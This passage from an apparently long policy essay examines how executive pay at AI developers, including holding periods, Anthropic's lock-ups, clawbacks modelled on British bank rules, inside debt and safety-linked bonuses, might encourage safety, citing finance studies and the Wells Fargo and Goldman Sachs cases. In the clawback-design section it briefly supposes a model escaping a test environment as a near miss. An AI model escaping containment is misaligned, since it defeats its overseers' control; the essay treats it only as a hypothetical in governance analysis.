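The Wall Street Journal (2016) reports that there were 808 proposals in all, though this kind of comparison depends on those with close votes. Flammer and Bansal found that after a proposal narrowly passed, companies became more valuable and invested more in long-term strategies such as innovation. Profits and sales growth improved within two years. An Ivey Business School article quotes Edmans's observation that operating performance dipped slightly at first, as one would expect if executives were giving up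 early profit for later gains.

Together, these studies are good evidence that the timing of pay changes how far ahead executives look. However, none of them measured accidents or harm to strangers. The Ivey article comes closest when it says the work shows that treating stakeholders well benefits the company in the long run, but stakeholders are usually people who deal with the company, such as employees and customers.

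An executive who can't sell her shares soon has a reason to protect spending that may pay off years from now. At an AI developer, that includes both safety research and larger data centres. If she expects greater capability to raise the share price more than greater safety would, a long holding period may lead her to build a more dangerous system.

### Objections

Executives dislike having their money tied up and want compensation for it. Suppose investors expect a share to return 8% a year, but a chief executive with most of her wealth in the company wants 15% to hold it. If she must keep $100 of shares for five years, they are worth only about $73 to her, and the company would have to grant about 37% more shares to make up the difference. FCLTGlobal's *The CEO Shareholder* notes that chief executives often discount the future at a different rate from their companies, so ordinary measures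 of pay duration can mislead. Gopalan and colleagues found that executives with longer pay duration earned more in total, but larger and faster-growing companies offered such pay, so the delay may not explain the higher pay.

For a company worth a trillion dollars, the extra cost of long vesting and holding periods is tiny compared with what executives' decisions can gain or lose. This cost matters more for junior staff, who may need the money for a house and can get a job at a rival that pays in cash.

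Executives can also cancel the effect of a holding period privately. They can hedge by buying a contract that pays out if the share price falls, or pledge the shares as security for a loan and spend the money now. Financial Express reports that Anthropic bans its executives from doing either. A long holding period has little effect without such a ban, which would have to continue after the executive leaves.

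Some shareholders may not want executives to have long holding periods. Gopalan and colleagues cite a theory by Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong that when shares are overvalued, existing shareholders can benefit from managers who push up the price, because the shareholders can sell to optimistic buyers. If AI shares are in a bubble, some of their owners probably prefer shorter holding periods for this reason.

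Economists also disagree about whether long-dated pay makes executives take more or less risk. In a model by Gopalan and colleagues, a chief executive who receives all her pay late takes less risk than shareholders want, because they can diversify their wealth and she can't. Shareholders therefore add some short-term pay to encourage her to take more risk. People worried about AI might welcome the caution that shareholders want to remove. But an executive who expects the shares to rise tenfold before she can sell may not be cautious, because a longer wait gives her more to gain from risky growth.

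Awards tied to very high targets make this worse. *More CEOs demand 'moonshot' pay* (Gerut, 2025) describes packages that pay billions if a company meets extreme targets over five to ten years, and almost nothing otherwise. Elon Musk reached the targets in two such awards at Tesla, though the second faced legal challenges. A similar award would give him a billion SpaceX shares if there is a colony of a million people on Mars.

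In a hypothetical example, a chief executive gets $1 billion if her company reaches a target value within ten years. A careful plan has a 30% chance of reaching the target. A hasty plan has a 35% chance, but also a 5% chance of a disaster that destroys the company. Her expected award is $300 million under the careful plan and $350 million under the hasty one. She gets nothing whether the company is destroyed or just misses the target, so the award favours haste despite its ten-year horizon. If she held ordinary shares, the risk of losing their entire value would at least count against the hasty plan.

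A board could address this by adding a safety condition to the award or keeping the right to recover pay after harm. Todd Sirras of the pay consultancy Semler Brossy told Gerut that he worries about moonshot awards spreading from founders to ordinary chief executives. His firm advises the committee that sets executive pay at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's pay and lock-ups

Anthropic's executive pay is not especially long-dated. In 2025 Dario Amodei received $654,167 in salary, about $4 million in options and about $9.3 million in restricted stock units, which turn into shares as they vest, according to Financial Express's account of the prospectus. The options vested within the year. One-twelfth of the stock units was due to vest in February 2026 and the rest quarterly. If the instalments are equal, the last would vest in November 2028. That gives a pay duration of about one year, less than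 the average of 1.44 years for chief executives two decades ago. The units also could not vest until the registration for the public offering took effect, so he had a reason to complete the listing.

For the founders, though, new awards are small compared with their existing holdings. The stock units that Anthropic granted Amodei between June 2025 and July 2026 total about 4.6 million shares, worth roughly $384 million at the offering price. The co-founders' combined stake is worth nearly $150 billion, or about $21 billion each if split evenly. Even a ten-year wait for the new shares would affect less than 2% of a stake that size. A rule meant to lengthen the founders' horizons would have to cover the shares they already own.

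New grants matter more to hired executives. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, got options on 14 million shares when he joined in 2024. A quarter vested after a year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. If the company dismisses him around the time of a takeover, all his unvested shares and options can vest at once. Financial Express reports that the prospectus valued this protection at about $134 million at the end of 2025.

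The lock-ups are the only broad limit on selling shares that have already vested, and they are short.

| Holders | When they can sell |
| --- | --- |
| Employees other than the co-founders | 10% on the first day and another 35% after the first results; later sales need a preset trading plan |
| Most other existing holders | In stages, with restrictions of up to 180 days |
| Co-founders | Up to 29% from May 2027 or shortly after first-quarter results, if earlier; the rest by November 2027 |
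| Holders of more than 0.5% | In stages, with restrictions of up to 365 days |

The Tech Portal counts about 3.6 billion shares that holders can sell before the main deadlines, several times the 980 million in the public offering. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes an early release for the founders, which would cover about $43 billion of shares at the offering price. Musk accepted slightly stricter terms at SpaceX, where he can't sell for 366 days and has no early release, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales in Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026).

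Lock-ups mainly protect the share price from a sudden flood of sales. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that investors were worried about this on Anthropic's second day of trading, when only about 6% of the company was available to the public. Staggering the releases spreads out the supply, but several of the largest come just after quarterly results. Edmans and colleagues found that chief executives sold heavily just after good earnings news, so tying releases to results may make insiders care more about each quarter.

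Anthropic's trading plans offer some protection. Under a preset plan, employees state in advance how many shares they will sell, at what price and when. The law requires a 30-day wait before the first sale, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. An employee who learned of a dangerous fault in a model could not start a plan and sell the next day. Managers may also speak more freely to staff, perhaps including about safety problems, if they worry less that someone will trade on what they hear. But two months is a very short holding period, and an employee who has set a sale date still wants the price to be high that day.

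Anthropic took the opposite approach with its trustees, who may not own its shares. Each receives $400,000 a year in cash, which cannot depend on Anthropic's profits, and the chair receives another $25,000. The trustees therefore lose no money if a precaution lowers the share price in the short or long term.

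## Clawbacks and pay withheld after later harm

An executive with a long holding period loses money if the share price falls. But a product can do a great deal of harm without hurting the share price, especially when the victims aren't customers. In principle, a clawback can deal with this, because a company can write a pay contract under which an executive loses money after a particular kind of harm, whatever the share price does.

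A company can cancel pay that it has awarded but not yet handed over, which is called malus, or take back pay that the executive already has, which is called clawback. People often use the two words interchangeably, as the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority points out in its guidance to banks. The difference matters because a company can simply keep money it still holds, but may have to sue to recover money that the executive has already spent.

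A rule for clawing back or withholding pay must specify what event allows the company to take the money (the trigger), how old the pay can be (the look-back period), whose pay is at risk, and who decides whether to take it.

### The American rule for listed companies

Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq had to adopt a clawback policy by 1 December 2023. According to the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, a guide from the American stock market regulator to its Rule 10D-1, a company that has to correct accounts it has already published (an accounting restatement) must recover the extra pay that executives received because of the error. The rule applies to pay received in the three completed financial years before the company needed the restatement. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer notes that it covers current and former executive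 officers, even if nobody did anything wrong.

If an executive got a $10 million bonus for reaching a profit target, but the corrected profits would have earned her only $6 million, she must return $4 million. The board can let her keep the money only in a few circumstances, for instance if it has made a reasonable attempt to recover it and enforcing the policy would cost more than the $4 million.

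An AI disaster doesn't trigger this rule. If a model helps someone bring down a power grid, the developer's accounts for the year of the release can still be correct, because any losses from the disaster, however large, belong in later accounts.

The rule also doesn't cover much of what AI executives earn. The company calculates the repayment from a corrected financial measure, so it has nothing to recalculate for shares that vest with time alone. Most of Dario Amodei's 2025 pay from Anthropic seems to be of this kind. Anthropic needed a compliant policy to list on Nasdaq, and OpenAI will need one if it lists on either exchange. Both companies could adopt broader policies, but the rule doesn't require them to.

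### The British rules for banks

British banks must try to recover bonuses for more than accounting errors. Under rules from the PRA (2025), a bank must make all reasonable efforts to recover an employee's bonus if there is reasonable evidence that the employee misbehaved or made a material error, or if the bank or the employee's part of it suffers a material failure of risk management. After a serious fall in profits, the bank should also consider cutting pay it hasn't yet handed over. The PRA says in its guidance that a failure of risk management can count even if the bank lost nothing.

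The clawback period for better-paid staff is at least seven years from the award. For senior managers, the bank can extend it to ten if it or a regulator has begun an investigation. The bank can claw back pay even after someone leaves. The rules apply to "material risk takers", meaning staff whose work can significantly change the bank's risks. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) reports that Barclays had 1,746 of them in 2020, though a later reform is meant to reduce the number.

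Banks themselves decide whether to withhold or claw back pay, under the supervision of the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The PRA expects them to look beyond the staff who caused the problem to those who should have known about it and to senior staff who set the bank's culture.

British banks must also defer part of each large bonus, so they can cancel that part before it is paid. In October 2025 the PRA cut the minimum deferral period for the most senior managers from seven years to four. It also stopped requiring them to wait a further six to twelve months before selling deferred shares, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. The clawback period stayed at seven years.

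The regulators wanted British banks to compete better for staff, and they had some evidence that four years was long enough to defer pay. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) reports that banks discovered 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. So about 30% came to light after four years, when a bank may have paid out everything. Banks can also pay the deferred sum in equal yearly instalments, so an employee can have three quarters of it after three years, while more than half of the bad outcomes are still unknown.

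### A harm that takes six years to trace

Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027 and awards the executive responsible a £1 million bonus in January 2028. In July 2033, investigators trace a serious cyberattack to a weakness in the model that the executive had known about and ignored. The table shows what would happen if the developer had to follow Britain's rules for banks, though no British rule of this kind covers AI developers.

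| Rules | Pay the company could cancel | Pay it could try to take back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American rule for listed companies | Nothing | Nothing |
| British bank rules before October 2025 | £240,000 | £760,000 |
| British bank rules now | Nothing | £1 million |

Under the old British rules, the company would have deferred £600,000 and paid it in five instalments between January 2031 and January 2035. In July 2033 it would still hold the last two. Under the current rules it would have to defer only £468,000 (40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest), and it could finish paying that in January 2032. It could claw back the whole bonus until January 2035, or until January 2038 if it acted in time to extend the period.

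The American rule would recover none of the bonus she earned in 2027, even if the company also found an error in its accounts in 2033, because the look-back period would cover only pay for 2030 to 2032.

### Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs

Boards can recover pay even when there was no accounting error, if their contracts allow it. Employees of Wells Fargo, an American bank, had opened as many as two million accounts that customers hadn't asked for (Wieczner, 2017). When the board published its investigation on 10 April 2017, it clawed back another $28 million from John Stumpf, the former chief executive, and cancelled about $47 million in share options belonging to Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the division responsible (Keller, 2017, *Wells Fargo Board Blames Ex-CEO, Other Exec for Much of Fake Account*). With earlier penalties, Stumpf lost $69 million and Tolstedt $67 million, DW reports.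 The D&O Diary (2017) puts the total from all former officials at more than $180 million.

The board had been slow to act, and managers had ignored warnings for more than a decade. In late 2015, several directors pressed Stumpf to remove Tolstedt, but he refused and called her "the best banker in America", according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. The large recoveries came only after the scandal became public. A committee of independent directors then ran an inquiry with an outside law firm, according to a California State Assembly paper. Tolstedt's lawyers rejected the inquiry's findings.

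Goldman Sachs took even longer to act. The Federal Reserve (2020) reports that in 2012 and 2013 the bank arranged $6.5 billion of bonds for 1MDB, a Malaysian state company that became the centre of a huge fraud. On 22 October 2020 it agreed to pay more than $2.9 billion to settle the investigations. The same day, Goldman Sachs (2020) said it would recover or withhold about $174 million from current and former staff.

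| People | Amount | How Goldman would get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three former employees implicated in the scheme | $76 million | It held $24 million and had to pursue the rest |
| Five retired senior executives | $67 million | Mostly by cancelling awards from 2011; some had to return money |
| Four current executives | $31 million | By reducing their pay for 2020 |

Goldman granted the five retired executives long-term awards in 2011 and still hadn't finished paying them nine years later, so it could cancel whatever it still held. One executive who already had his money agreed to give most of it back, and the bank was still negotiating with another. Goldman held less than a third of what it wanted from the three people most closely involved in the crimes. This is good evidence for long deferral, since a right to claw money back was worth much less to Goldman than still holding the money.

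Goldman also cut the pay of senior executives it didn't accuse of anything. It said none of them had known about the crimes at the time, but it called the affair an "institutional failure". David Solomon, the chief executive, received $17.5 million for 2020, $10 million less than he would otherwise have got, according to Fox Business' *Goldman CEO David Solomon takes $10M pay cut for Malaysian investment scandal*. The board had prepared for this by adding a forfeiture clause to its share awards for 2018, according to Jokela (2020) in *$174 Million Quasi-Clawback*.

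The $174 million was only about 6% of the settlement, and shareholders paid the settlement itself. That is little as compensation, but clawbacks are mainly supposed to change what executives do beforehand, and $10 million is a lot for one person to lose. We can't tell from either case whether executives at other banks became more careful.

### How executives and shareholders respond

The best study of how clawbacks change behaviour has discouraging results. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation*, studied accounting clawbacks, which many American companies adopted before the law required them. They matched 236 companies that had adopted one with 236 similar companies that hadn't, and compared how the two groups changed.

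Executives with clawbacks did less of the accounting manipulation that could lose them their bonuses. Among companies whose accounting entries inflated profits, the inflation fell by about 2% of assets. But companies with clawbacks also cut spending on research, advertising and overheads by about 2.4% of assets, which raises the current year's profit without giving auditors anything to object to. Overall manipulation, counting both kinds, did not fall and may have risen slightly. Companies that made more of these spending cuts had better profits and share returns for a while, but the improvement had disappeared after three years.

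The companies chose to adopt clawbacks, so something else may have changed at the same time. The researchers could match them only on observable traits such as size and growth. Still, the result fits the survey by Graham and colleagues, in which finance chiefs said they would rather cut useful spending than adjust the accounts.

The switch was strongest at fast-growing companies and at those with many short-term institutional investors. AI developers belong in the first group. Biddle, Chan and Joo (2023) found that companies with clawbacks also moved investment from research to buildings and equipment. Companies deduct research spending from profit straight away but spread the cost of equipment over several years. An AI executive under the same pressure might cut safety research and keep building data centres.

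A clawback for harm would presumably invite similar evasion. If executives lost pay only after cyberattacks, for example, they would have a reason to put less effort into preventing other harms.

Shareholders can respond too, because they approve the contracts. Hoffmann and colleagues argue in a theoretical paper that bankers took excessive risks before 2008 because their shareholders wanted them to. The shareholders expected the government to rescue a failing bank, so they could borrow cheaply and leave much of any loss to taxpayers. A rule that delays bonuses doesn't change what shareholders want, and they can rewrite the rest of the contract, for example by raising salaries.

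In the model, a compulsory delay in pay works like a tax on shareholders, because employees want more money if they have to wait for it. The effect on risk depends on whether the tax falls more heavily on contracts that encourage care or on contracts that encourage risk. As a made-up example, suppose it costs shareholders $12 million to hire a manager on terms that make her careful, and $9 million on terms that don't. If her care is worth $4 million to them, they will pay the extra $3 million. If a long compulsory delay raises the two costs to $18 million and $13 million, care costs an extra $5 million, so the shareholders stop paying for it and the bank becomes more dangerous.

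Hoffmann and colleagues find that, in their model, delaying pay for long enough always backfires. A moderate delay reliably reduces risk only when employees have lucrative offers elsewhere. Otherwise, the effect depends on how quickly bad decisions show up. Senior AI staff surely have such offers, so a moderate delay might work better for them than for many bankers. But the model can't be used to work out how many years would be moderate at an AI developer, and nobody has tested it there.

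The researchers would rather make bank shareholders put up more of their own money, so that the shareholders themselves want careful managers. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to make developers pay for more of the harm they risk causing, through liability or compulsory fees. If shareholders are happy with the risk, a clawback imposed by law is likely to be a weak substitute.

### Designing a clawback for AI harm

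A clawback for AI harm could borrow much from the British bank rules. It might apply when a model contributed to serious harm, or came close to doing so, and there was reasonable evidence that the company had mismanaged the risk. Ignoring a warning or skipping a safety test would count as mismanagement. The rule would cover executives and anyone else with the power to approve a release. The company would withhold half of their bonuses and share awards for four or five years, and it could claw back the rest for ten years.

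Attributing harm to a particular developer is difficult. Suppose criminals attack a hospital using models from two developers and some stolen software, and the hospital hadn't updated its own systems. Nobody could say precisely how much of the damage each developer caused. The American rule can apply regardless of blame because corrected accounts give an exact figure for the repayment, but there is no such figure for this attack. However, a clawback doesn't have to divide up the damage as a court would. It is enough to establish that the model played a real part in the attack and that the executive had handled the risk badly.

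Even that requires evidence from years earlier. If the developer deleted its test results after two years, investigators in 2033 couldn't find out what the executive had known in 2027. The company would have to keep test results, warnings and records of who approved each release for the full ten years. It should also penalise executives who ought to have known about a danger, as the PRA expects of banks, because otherwise they could protect their pay by not reading the test results.

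For the largest harms, the rule has to apply to near misses, as Weil's punitive damages would. Suppose a model escapes from a test environment but does no damage. A British bank with a comparable failure of risk management would have grounds to cut pay, and an AI developer could have the same grounds.

However, often only the company knows about a near miss, so its staff have a reason to keep quiet. Companies with accounting clawbacks correct their accounts less often, but Chan and colleagues cite a warning that this may be because executives have become reluctant to disclose errors. Suppose reporting a near miss would cost an executive $5 million, and there is a 20% chance that it would come out even if she kept quiet. If the penalty is the same either way, silence costs her only $1 million on average. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed $25 million before reporting became cheaper.

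Smaller penalties for people who report problems would help. If the executive lost only $1 million after a prompt report, a penalty of just over $5 million for concealment would be enough. The PRA tells banks to consider cutting the pay of risk and compliance staff who were responsible for a failure. A developer that did this to its safety researchers would give them a reason not to test a model again after release, unless it protected those who admitted their mistakes. Collective penalties like Goldman's encourage colleagues to watch each other, but also to hide problems together.

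Staff who leave are easier to hold accountable for later harm if the company hasn't paid them yet. An independent trustee could hold the withheld pay, so that an executive who joined a rival would neither collect it early nor lose it just for leaving. The rival might still promise to make up whatever she lost. The PRA treats this kind of arrangement as prohibited hedging. An AI developer could ban such arrangements in the original contract, but it might never find out about a private promise.

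Boards may be unwilling to act, as Wells Fargo's was for years. At a company like Meta, directors who wanted to claw back the founder's pay would need his votes to keep their seats. Anthropic's trust chooses most of the board, which might make it easier for the directors to penalise a founder. A regulator with the power to recover pay may also fail to use it. A 2002 American law let the SEC recover bonuses after misconduct led to a restatement, but Chan and colleagues report that the SEC rarely did so, probably because it had few resources and misconduct was hard to prove.

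A better approach might be to make the board's inaction costly for the executive. The PRA expects banks to stop deferred awards from vesting as soon as an investigation begins and to release them only after a decision. Under a similar rule at an AI developer, the money would stay frozen if the board did nothing. An outside panel could open the investigation and make the final decision, which would leave less room for loyalty to a chief executive.

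Clawing back or withholding only pay wouldn't matter much to Anthropic's founders, because their pay is tiny next to the shares they already own. They would have to agree to put those shares at risk too. Even then, Anthropic could hardly claw back shares the founders had given to a charity that had already sold them and spent the money.

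## Debt-like pay and personal liability for executives

A clawback works only if somebody decides to use it. Shares lose value automatically when a company gets into trouble, but they only weakly deter an executive from risking disaster, however long she has to keep them. Their price can rise tenfold or more but can't fall below zero. Once her shares are nearly worthless, she has little to lose by gambling.

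Someone who has lent the company money is in almost the opposite position. She gets back at most her money plus interest, so a spectacular success earns her nothing extra, but she can lose most of her money in a collapse.

### Shareholders and lenders in three outcomes

Suppose a company owes its lenders $60 billion. It has to pay them before the shareholders get anything.

| Outcome | Value of the company | Lenders get | Shareholders get |
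| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | $200 billion | $60 billion | $140 billion |
| Failure | $50 billion | $50 billion | Nothing |
| Disaster | $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |

The shareholders have no financial reason to care whether a failure turns into a disaster. The lenders lose another $40 billion if it does.

Now suppose the company can either test a new system thoroughly or release it after a quick check. With thorough testing, success and failure are equally likely and there is no risk of disaster. With a quick check, the odds are 55% for success, 20% for failure and 25% for disaster. The quick release raises the shareholders' expected payoff from $70 billion to $77 billion but lowers the lenders' from $55 billion to $45.5 billion, so the combined expected payoff falls by $2.5 billion. Economists use the term risk-shifting when shareholders gain from extra risk at lenders'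 expense. If all the payoffs arrive in the same year, patient shareholders will prefer the quick release just as impatient ones do.

### Paying executives like lenders

Inside debt is pay that makes an executive one of her company's creditors. It is usually a pension or deferred salary that the company promises to pay years later, and may not be able to pay in full if it becomes insolvent. Michael Jensen and William Meckling pointed out in 1976 that a manager who owned equal proportions of the company's debt and shares would gain nothing by helping shareholders at creditors' expense, or the reverse. In the example, an executive with 0.1% of the shares expects $70 million from thorough testing and $77 million from the quick release. If she also held 0.1% of the debt, she would expect $125 million from the testing and $122.5 million from the quick release, so she would choose the testing.

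Edmans and Liu (2011) argue in *Inside Debt* that giving managers equal percentages of the debt and the shares is usually inefficient, because they need extra shares to motivate them to work hard. In the example, the executive would choose the testing as long as her percentage of the debt was about three quarters of her percentage of the shares.

Edmans and Liu also explain why inside debt works better than a bonus that depends on the company staying solvent. That bonus pays nothing after either a failure or a disaster. Inside debt would pay about 83 cents on the dollar after the failure and 17 cents after the disaster, so the executive would have a reason to limit the damage even when she could no longer save the company.

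Edmans argues in an article for City AM that directors, though elected by shareholders, have reason to protect lenders, because lenders who expect risk-shifting will charge the company more to borrow. Lenders can also write limits on investment into the loan, but those limits may block good projects along with bad ones. Edmans and Liu (2010) mention that AIG, the insurer the American government rescued in 2008, had recently tied executives' pay to the value of its debt.

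Inside debt was common long before then. In *Pay Me Later*, Sundaram and Yermack (2007) studied the pensions of chief executives at 237 large companies. The yearly growth in these pensions made up about 10% of the executives' pay, and about 13% for those aged 61 to 65. Chief executives with more debt-like pay ran their companies more conservatively and reduced the risk of default. The theory predicts this, though cautious people may also prefer jobs with large pensions.

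Investors seem to believe that inside debt matters. Wei and Yermack (2011) found that when companies first disclosed their top executives' retirement plans, bond prices rose and share prices fell. That would make sense if investors expected executives to be more cautious, partly at shareholders' expense.

How closely an executive's pension resembles debt depends on its terms. According to *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts*, special pensions for executives are often unsecured promises, but companies set money aside for the ordinary staff pensions that executives also receive. Executives may be able to put other deferred pay into shares, or withdraw it before they retire. An executive who can withdraw her money when she sees trouble coming bears little of a creditor's risk.

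### Bank chiefs before 2008

After the financial crisis, many people blamed bankers' pay. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) use the term "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis" for the view that pay encouraged risks that benefited bank executives at the expense of long-term shareholders. If this hypothesis is right, banks whose chief executives had more of their own money in the bank's shares should have done better in the crisis.

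Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied 95 American banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, about eight times a year's pay. Banks whose chiefs stood to gain more from a higher share price did worse in the crisis. A potential gain one standard deviation larger was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower from July 2007 to December 2008. The result held after they allowed for bank size, and also when they left out the investment banks.

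They found no significant link with share returns when they measured the chief executive's stake as a percentage of the bank instead of in dollars. So the study is better evidence that large stakes failed to protect banks than that large stakes harmed them.

The chief executives had not sold their shares in anticipation of the crash, either. More than three quarters reported no sales, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no trades that hedged against a fall in the share price. The average loss on shares was $31.5 million, though the median was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the executives probably took risks they wrongly believed were good for shareholders.

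Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, replied that these losses left out the money executives had already made. They examined the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. The chairman of Bear Stearns had shares worth $963 million at the peak and eventually got $61 million for them. But he and his colleagues had been collecting bonuses and selling shares for years. The table gives rough totals for each team of five, in January 2009 dollars.

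| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | $800 million | $600 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | Over $300 million | Over $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options, 2000–2008 | $1.1 billion | $850 million |
| Total cash taken out | $1.4 billion | $1 billion |

Both teams sold more shares before the collapse than they still held when it came, and they kept all their bonuses. Shareholders who held on from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money, while the executives made a large profit. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives can't have expected the collapse, or they would have sold everything, and that their decisions may have been honest mistakes. They argue only that pay gave these executives a reason to improve short-term results at the risk of large losses later, so it would be wrong to rule out pay as a cause.

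Both accounts can be true, since the executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman were rich enough to lose a fortune even after cashing out a large sum. The reply is a good argument for longer holding periods, because a ban on selling would have left them with far more to lose. But Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results suggest that a ban might not have changed much. Most of the chief executives they studied kept their shares voluntarily, and a holding period can't make executives avoid a risk they don't see. It might make them look harder for risks, though, if they knew from the start that they could never sell in time.

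Large shareholdings may also have given bank chiefs the wrong goal. Banks borrow heavily, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz note that deposit insurance can make extra risk profitable for a bank's shareholders. A chief who thought like a long-term shareholder might therefore still take more risk than depositors or taxpayers would want. Neither study tested whether more debt-like pay would have prevented this.

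### New England bankers and their wives' property

Better evidence on exposure to loss comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), which studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, after changes in marriage law had left some bankers with much less to lose than others. Before those changes, much of a woman's property became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take it. The new laws protected the wife's property, but reduced liability only for bankers who married after the change.

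Suppose two bankers each have $20,000 and their wives each brought $30,000 to the marriage. If both must personally pay their banks' debts, the one who married before the law could lose $50,000, while the one who married after it could lose only $20,000.

Koudijs and colleagues compared banks by whether their managers had married before or after such laws. Banks whose managers had married afterwards borrowed more relative to their capital, took longer to recognise losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for bankers whose liability had fallen most.

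Few bankers would have chosen their wedding date in order to take more risks with their banks. Those who married later were probably younger, which might have made them bolder, but youth alone wouldn't easily explain why the effects were larger when liability fell by more.

Patience doesn't explain the results well either. The laws changed how much bankers could lose, not when they got paid or how soon they could sell their shares. A banker who married after the law could plan as far ahead as one who married before it and still have less reason to avoid a collapse. Waikar (2018), in an article for Stanford's business school, takes the findings to show that banks are better off when their managers are liable for bad investments.

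### Would it work at an AI developer?

Anthropic held about $112 billion in cash in mid-2026, so it could still pay an executive's pension after a disappointing product. Inside debt, such as that pension, would lose much of its value only if something went terribly wrong, which is when an executive ought to lose money.

Debt-like pay could change the decision in the earlier worked example, where a $1 trillion company refuses to spend $10 billion to cut the probability of a disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%. Leaving discounting aside, an executive with $100 million of shares would lose $1 million if the company paid for the measure, and the lower risk would be worth only $400,000 to her. If she instead had $100 million of deferred pay that the disaster would wipe out, she would get the same $400,000 benefit and lose nothing. She would therefore support a precaution that even very patient shareholders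 would reject.

An executive who held only deferred pay would also support precautions that hardly worked, and she would have little financial reason to build anything useful. This is why Edmans and Liu want managers to hold shares as well. But an executive with $100 million of shares would need more than $150 million of deferred pay before she favoured the measure. If Anthropic's seven co-founders split their stake evenly, each owns about $21 billion of shares at the offering price and would need over $31 billion of deferred pay. That comes to about $220 billion in total, roughly twice the cash Anthropic had in June. Inside debt is more realistic for hired executives than for co-founders.

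A more basic objection is that creditors care whether the company can pay them, and have no financial reason to care about harm to outsiders. If criminals use a model to do $30 billion of damage to hospitals and the developer never has to pay for it, the executive's pension is as safe as before.

Legal liability would partly fix this, because victims who win in court become creditors too. Suppose a developer with $50 billion of assets owes $60 billion to its lenders and pensioners, and courts then award victims $940 billion. If all the claims rank equally, everyone gets five cents on the dollar, and an executive's $50 million pension shrinks to $2.5 million. If the victims' claims come to $20 trillion, her pension is worth about $125,000. Because she would already lose most of her pension in a trillion-dollar disaster, inside debt gives her little extra reason to avoid a far worse one. It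 would also be a weak incentive if she expected the government to rescue the company's creditors, unless her contract cancelled her deferred pay in a rescue.

Personal liability has a similar limit, because an executive can lose no more than she owns. But like a clawback, it can change what she does beforehand even if it doesn't fully compensate the victims. The New England bankers presumably couldn't have repaid all their depositors, but having their own money at risk still seems to have made them more careful.

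The threat of losing everything might also drive careful people away. Suppose a cautious candidate for a senior job has $50 million and thinks there is a 1% chance that a court will take it all. She would want at least $500,000 in extra pay to accept that risk, while an overconfident rival who sees no risk would ask for none. The company could end up hiring the person the rule was supposed to restrain. It would help to make executives liable only when they had ignored a known danger or skipped a required test. The cautious candidate might then put her risk at 0.1% and ask for $50,000, a trivial amount for a large developer. This narrower rule would still frighten some good people, particularly if they expected courts to judge their decisions with hindsight.

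Executives would also try to avoid paying. They could ask the company to cover any damages, buy insurance, or move their houses and savings into trusts or a spouse's name. A law on personal liability would have to restrict all of these. The New England bankers became less careful after a law put part of their household's wealth beyond the reach of creditors, and an executive with a good lawyer could arrange similar protection.

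## Bonuses tied to safety measures

Safety-linked pay is a bonus or share award whose size depends on a safety measure. It can change every year, before anything has gone badly wrong. By contrast, an executive's pension loses much of its value only when her company is nearly ruined, and personal liability costs her nothing until somebody wins in court. Safety-linked pay can also cover harm to outsiders that never affects the share price, if the board picks a measure that includes such harm. It is hard to find a measure that an executive can improve only by making the company safer.

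### Four ways to put safety into pay

Boards usually set a target bonus, which an executive gets if the year goes to plan, and pay more or less depending on results. Suppose an executive has a target bonus of $1 million and is due another $4 million in long-term shares. Profits are high enough to earn her 120% of the target, but the company's safety record is terrible. The table shows what she would get under four rules.

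| Method | Rule | Bonus | Shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | Safety counts for 20% of the bonus | $960,000 | $4 million |
| Multiplier | The board multiplies the bonus by 0% to 120% for safety, and picks 50% | $600,000 | $4 million |
| Threshold | Any death cancels the bonus | Nothing | $4 million |
| Condition on long-term shares | Missing a safety goal costs a quarter of the shares | $1.2 million | $3 million |

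Making safety one weighted part of the bonus is the mildest of these rules, because good profits make up for nearly everything an executive loses on safety. A threshold is much harsher, but if a death in January loses her the year's bonus, the rule gives her no further reason to be careful until the next year. It also gives her a strong reason to argue that a death had nothing to do with the company.

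### How a bonus draws effort away from other work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) contains the best-known warning about such bonuses. It considers employees with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

Suppose the manager of an oil rig will happily work 50 hours a week for a flat salary and doesn't mind how she divides the time. Her company asks her to spend 30 hours preventing injuries and 20 preventing blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil and gas. The company can count injuries, but it can't observe the probability of a blowout. If it offers a bonus worth $100 for each hour she spends preventing injuries, she loses $100 in bonus for each hour she spends preventing blowouts, so she moves all 20 of those hours to injuries. The bonus seems to be working because the injury rate improves, but a blowout becomes more likely.

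An employee responsible for preventing both injuries and blowouts will work on both only if an extra hour on each is equally rewarding. The company can't measure her work on preventing blowouts, so it can't pay for it, and it therefore shouldn't pay extra for preventing injuries either. A flat salary can be better than an injury bonus, even if the bonus reduces injuries as intended.

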